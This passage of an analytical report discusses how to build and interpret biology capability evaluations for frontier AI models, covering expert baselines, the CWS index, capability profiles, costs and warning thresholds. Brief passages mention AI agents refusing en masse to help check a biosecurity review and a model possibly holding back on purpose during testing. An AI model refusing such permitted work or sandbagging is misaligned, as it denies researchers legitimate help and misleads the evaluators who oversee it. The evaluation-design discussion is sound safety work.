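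Real results would be less clear. With 30 people in each group, the 40-point gap on the odd specimen has a margin of error of about 23 points, so the tester couldn't detect a 10-point gap. In the matched sets, only about four people per group would see each version. The tester would have to classify kinds of questions, such as all those with a changed rule, and leave individual questions alone unless they were obviously faulty.

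A tester should choose practitioners for their record of getting experiments to work, if such records exist, rather than for the length of their careers. Ericsson notes, for example, that doctors' accuracy in diagnosing heart sounds doesn't improve with years of professional experience.

The marking scheme can also rank experts below novices, as medical examiners found with their long simulated cases. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues, in which experienced clinicians scored worse than trainees and students on checklists but better when examiners gave an overall rating. If practitioners do worse than well-read students, the tester should check the marking scheme before throwing out the question.

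"Expert level" also depends on how the tester summarizes the experts' answers. For the Gryphon questions, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a baseline of 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, in addition to the consensus figure of 80%. GPT-6 Astra's plain score of 63.3% is about the same as that individual expert's score and far below the consensus figure.

Passing all these checks shows only that a question works for people. A model has been trained on more text than any student has read, so it may recall the answer to a question that people need experience to solve. The changed-rule versions are meant to detect this.

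### Judgments with no answer key

Some of an expert's most valuable judgments have no answer key, such as which of several research plans is most likely to work. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index (CWS) is a way of checking them. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed it in 2003. They reasoned that a good judge must give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case on different occasions:

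CWS = (variance between cases)/(variance across repeated judgments of one case)

Suppose two judges rate three plans from 0 to 100, twice each:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 20, 22 | 50, 52 | 80, 78 |
| Second judge | 30, 60 | 50, 40 | 70, 45 |

The first judge's average ratings for the three plans are 21, 51 and 79, and the overall average is 50.3. The numerator is the sum of the squared differences between each plan's average and 50.3, multiplied by two because each plan has two ratings, then divided by two, the number of plans minus one. This gives about 1,683. For the denominator, every rating is 1 point from its plan's average, so the six squared differences add up to 6, and dividing by the number of plans gives 2. The index is 1,683/2, or about 841.

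The second judge's average ratings for the three plans are 45, 45 and 57.5. The same steps give a numerator of about 104 and a denominator of about 271, so the index is about 0.38. This judge's two ratings of the same plan differ more than the ratings of different plans. With only three plans, someone picking numbers at random would score above 0.88 half the time and above 9.5 one time in twenty, so a real test needs many more cases.

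The index reflects skill to some extent. When twelve experienced golfers putted at a target, their ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking for accuracy, even though the index doesn't use the target's position. For twenty students doing quick mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. But the index can miss differences we would expect. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the danger in various weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, the groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly.

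A judge who is consistent but wrong will still score very well. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, gives the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about the stars but whose predictions have nothing to do with reality. A model that rated plans by their length would score well for the same reason. A low score is therefore a good reason to distrust a judge, but a high score only justifies a further check, such as carrying out a few of the plans.

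If a tester sends a model exactly the same text twice, the model may return exactly the same number, which makes the formula's denominator zero and the index infinite. The second version should therefore contain the same facts in different words and a different order. Testers could also apply the index to the human graders who score models' reports for feasibility, since a grader who rates the same report inconsistently isn't much use as a standard.

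### A profile in place of an average

Averaging the scores from a test's separate parts would discard most of the information in them. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's average ability (2.25) exceeds the task's average demand (1.25), but the model will probably fail because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the model has only 2.

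Here is an invented result for a biology test built along these lines:

| Part of the test | Model | Well-read students | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 95 | 85 | 80 |
| Familiar problems, clues given | 88 | 60 | 82 |
| Familiar problems, clues buried | 80 | 35 | 76 |
| Changed rules | 52 | 20 | 55 |
| Naming missing information | 45 | 30 | 78 |
| Rejecting unworkable plans | 20 | 10 | 55 |
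| **Average** | **63** | **40** | **71** |

The profile shows that the model solves familiar problems better than practitioners do and copes with changed rules about as well, but often misses what a report has left out and is poor at telling good plans from bad ones. The averages alone make it look like a slightly weak practitioner.

For the novice-help levels, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, the results on familiar problems matter most, because these levels concern known threats. This model could probably diagnose most of the usual failures if it had the facts. Its weakness at asking for missing information would hurt novices especially, since they are the most likely to leave something out. But this weakness offers little protection, because anyone could give novices a checklist of what to report, and it might then quickly stop mattering. A cautious developer would treat the model as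 having reached these levels unless a laboratory trial gave good reason to think otherwise.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the definition of High capability doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, and no test can settle which is meant.

This model couldn't replace a specialist, as CB-2 requires, because it would approve too many bad plans. The same profile is much less reassuring about OpenAI's Critical level, which can also apply when a model enables an expert to develop a new threat. An expert can supply the missing facts and reject the bad plans.

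CSIS recommends that evaluations specify the actor, the resources the actor already has, the obstacle the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. A profile helps identify which obstacle the model removes, but the other three items require information about people and laboratories that no test of a model can provide.

### What would it cost?

Forty sets of eight versions make 320 questions. If each takes five hours to write and check at $100 an hour, they cost $160,000. Ninety people answering 40 questions each, at 15 minutes per question, would take 900 hours and cost another $90,000 at the same rate. The total of $250,000 is less than Righetti's estimate for VCT, but the hours are guesses, and the sorting and planning tasks would add to them.

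Models may not be able to do much of the work of building an evaluation. Turner (2026) asked a large group of AI agents to look for errors in a draft of *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review of the gap between test scores and real risk. So many refused because of the subject that Turner went back to checking by hand. A developer could use a version of its model that doesn't refuse, but outside test makers usually can't.

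A shortage of experts is a harder problem than money. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes an OpenAI set of 70 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a few experts have. If a field has five available specialists and three of them pass a question, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The pool is even smaller because people who wrote the questions can't take the test. Companies could share one panel of specialists and have each specialist answer more questions. Companies could also substitute harmless problems from larger fields, though these would be somewhat less realistic.

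Any of these scores can also be too low because the testers didn't get the model's best work, a problem known as weak elicitation. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* includes an extreme case in which experts scored about 20% on a test and OpenAI's released models scored about 0% because they refused every question. In a matched set, weak elicitation can distort the profile as well as the total. For example, if the software cuts off long documents, the model will do badly on buried clues, and the tester may conclude that it can't pick out what matters.

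Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says the company's tests should be conservative because other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does. The company tries to test with suitable tools and plenty of computing power. The matched sets add a small check. A model that often fails when the question supplies the facts, but passes when it has to remember them, has probably misread the question, run into a software problem or held back on purpose.

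### Three objections

The first objection, that only results matter, is right about the problems in the test, since someone whose experiment works doesn't care whether the advice came from memory or reasoning. But the developer also has to predict how the model will do on problems that aren't in the test. A model that solved the blank gel by recall will probably solve other well-documented failures and may fail at the odd specimen. If a developer could test every problem a user might bring, it wouldn't need to know how the model solves them.

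The objection does lead to a fair test of this design. If the profile predicts success in laboratory trials no better than a simple average does, it isn't worth the extra effort. Nobody has run this test, which would take several trials with different models.

The second objection is that recall alone may be enough to help with a known threat. That is true, so developers shouldn't discount a high score at the novice-help levels because of evidence that the model relied on recall. Low scores on the changed-rule questions are reassuring mainly about new threats. For known threats, they matter only if the novice's work goes wrong in an unusual way.

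The third objection, that demanding proof of expertise will delay safeguards, is the most serious. No developer can ethically test whether its model helps someone make a real weapon, so some of the evidence will always be missing. A company that wants to conclude that a model hasn't reached a given level needs to find only one doubtful step, and a more detailed test gives it more steps to choose from. With the invented profile above, it could point to the score of 20 for rejecting plans and stop there without being dishonest.

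A developer can separate the two questions by using the profile to describe what a model can do, and deciding on safeguards from evidence that falls well short of proof.

### Warning levels below the threshold

Google already uses two kinds of early warning. For each of its main thresholds, it sets an "alert threshold" meant to flag that a model might reach the main one before the next full assessment. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. Google also has a separate lower level for attacks with biological and similar weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers of less advanced models, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds.

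A developer could tie such levels to the parts of a profile. It would publish a list like this one before testing the model:

| The model matches practitioners at | Response |
|---|---|
| Familiar problems | Filter risky biology for the public and start a laboratory trial with novices |
| Naming missing information as well | Strengthen the filters, because the model can now make up for a novice's poor report |
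| Changed rules and rejecting bad plans as well | Limit advanced biology to vetted users and start a study with experts |

The invented model would trigger the first response but not the second. Each response depends on results that a developer can collect in weeks, and none requires showing that the model could help with a whole weapon.

The order of the levels is open to dispute. A model might become good at rejecting bad plans before it learns to ask novices the right questions, so a policy would need a rule for results that skip a level. The developer also has to define "matches" before testing. If a model counts as matching unless it is clearly worse, a small or noisy test will lead to more safeguards. If it counts only when it is clearly as good, the same test will lead to fewer safeguards, and the developer will have a reason to keep its tests small.

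A company may also change its warning levels. Google's framework lets the company update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the main level. That may be sensible, because some initial thresholds will be too low. But outsiders need to see each change and the reason for it, because otherwise a written threshold will constrain the company no more than an unwritten one.

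### Acting on an ambiguous profile

Suppose the model scores 52 on questions with changed rules, practitioners score 55, and the margin of error on the difference is 10 points. The easiest response is to ask more questions of that kind. If both the model and the practitioners answered four times as many, the margin would roughly halve. More questions won't help if the doubt is about how well the score predicts performance in a laboratory. A laboratory trial could address that doubt, but it wouldn't finish before the release date.

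OpenAI faced this kind of doubt in cybersecurity when it couldn't yet rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company acted before reaching a firm conclusion. It paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the level.

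The precaution turned out to be justified here, though one case can't show how often such precautions are justified. If the later tests had shown it was unnecessary, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work on part of the project. Precautions that stay in place are a greater burden. Constantin reports a computing overhead of about 20% for the new monitoring, and biology filters hinder legitimate researchers for as long as they are in use.

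In biology, the extra evidence may take a year to arrive, so a temporary safeguard can easily become permanent. A developer that adds a temporary safeguard should publish the date of the next review and the result that would justify lifting the safeguard. For the invented model, that result might be that novices with the model did no better than novices without it, in a trial large enough to detect a doubling of their success. If a newer model came out before the trial finished, the developer would have to show that the newer model's profile was no stronger than the tested model's before relying on the result.
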